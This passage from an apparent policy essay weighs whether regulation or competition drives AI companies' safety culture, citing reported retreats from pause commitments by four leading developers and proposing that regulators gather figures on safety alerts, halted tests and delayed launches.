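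Other people worry more that a culture without rules gives way to competition, and recent events support that worry. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. Each company may have had a defensible reason, but when several companies judge their risks relative to their competitors', one company lowering its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

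Rules have had some visible effect, but evidently not on every company. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Mistral, the French developer, had no framework and came last of the nine companies, although the European Union has gone further than most in regulating AI.

The worry about competition has better evidence so far, because four leading developers have already retreated from voluntary promises. The worry about box-ticking is still mostly a prediction in AI, though a well-founded one, since the investigators of Chernobyl warned against procedures that people follow mechanically. Both worries can be right. A duty that binds every competitor removes one excuse for dropping a safeguard, but whether it becomes a formality depends largely on what each company must show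 to comply.

A regulator would learn more about a company's culture from figures on how it handles safety problems than from a written statement, which a company can write well whatever its culture. The regulator could ask how many safety alerts staff received last year, how long they took to respond, how often they stopped a test, and how many launches the company delayed as a result. Managers could manipulate these figures too, for instance by stopping a few unimportant tests, so an auditor would still have to talk to the people who ran the tests.
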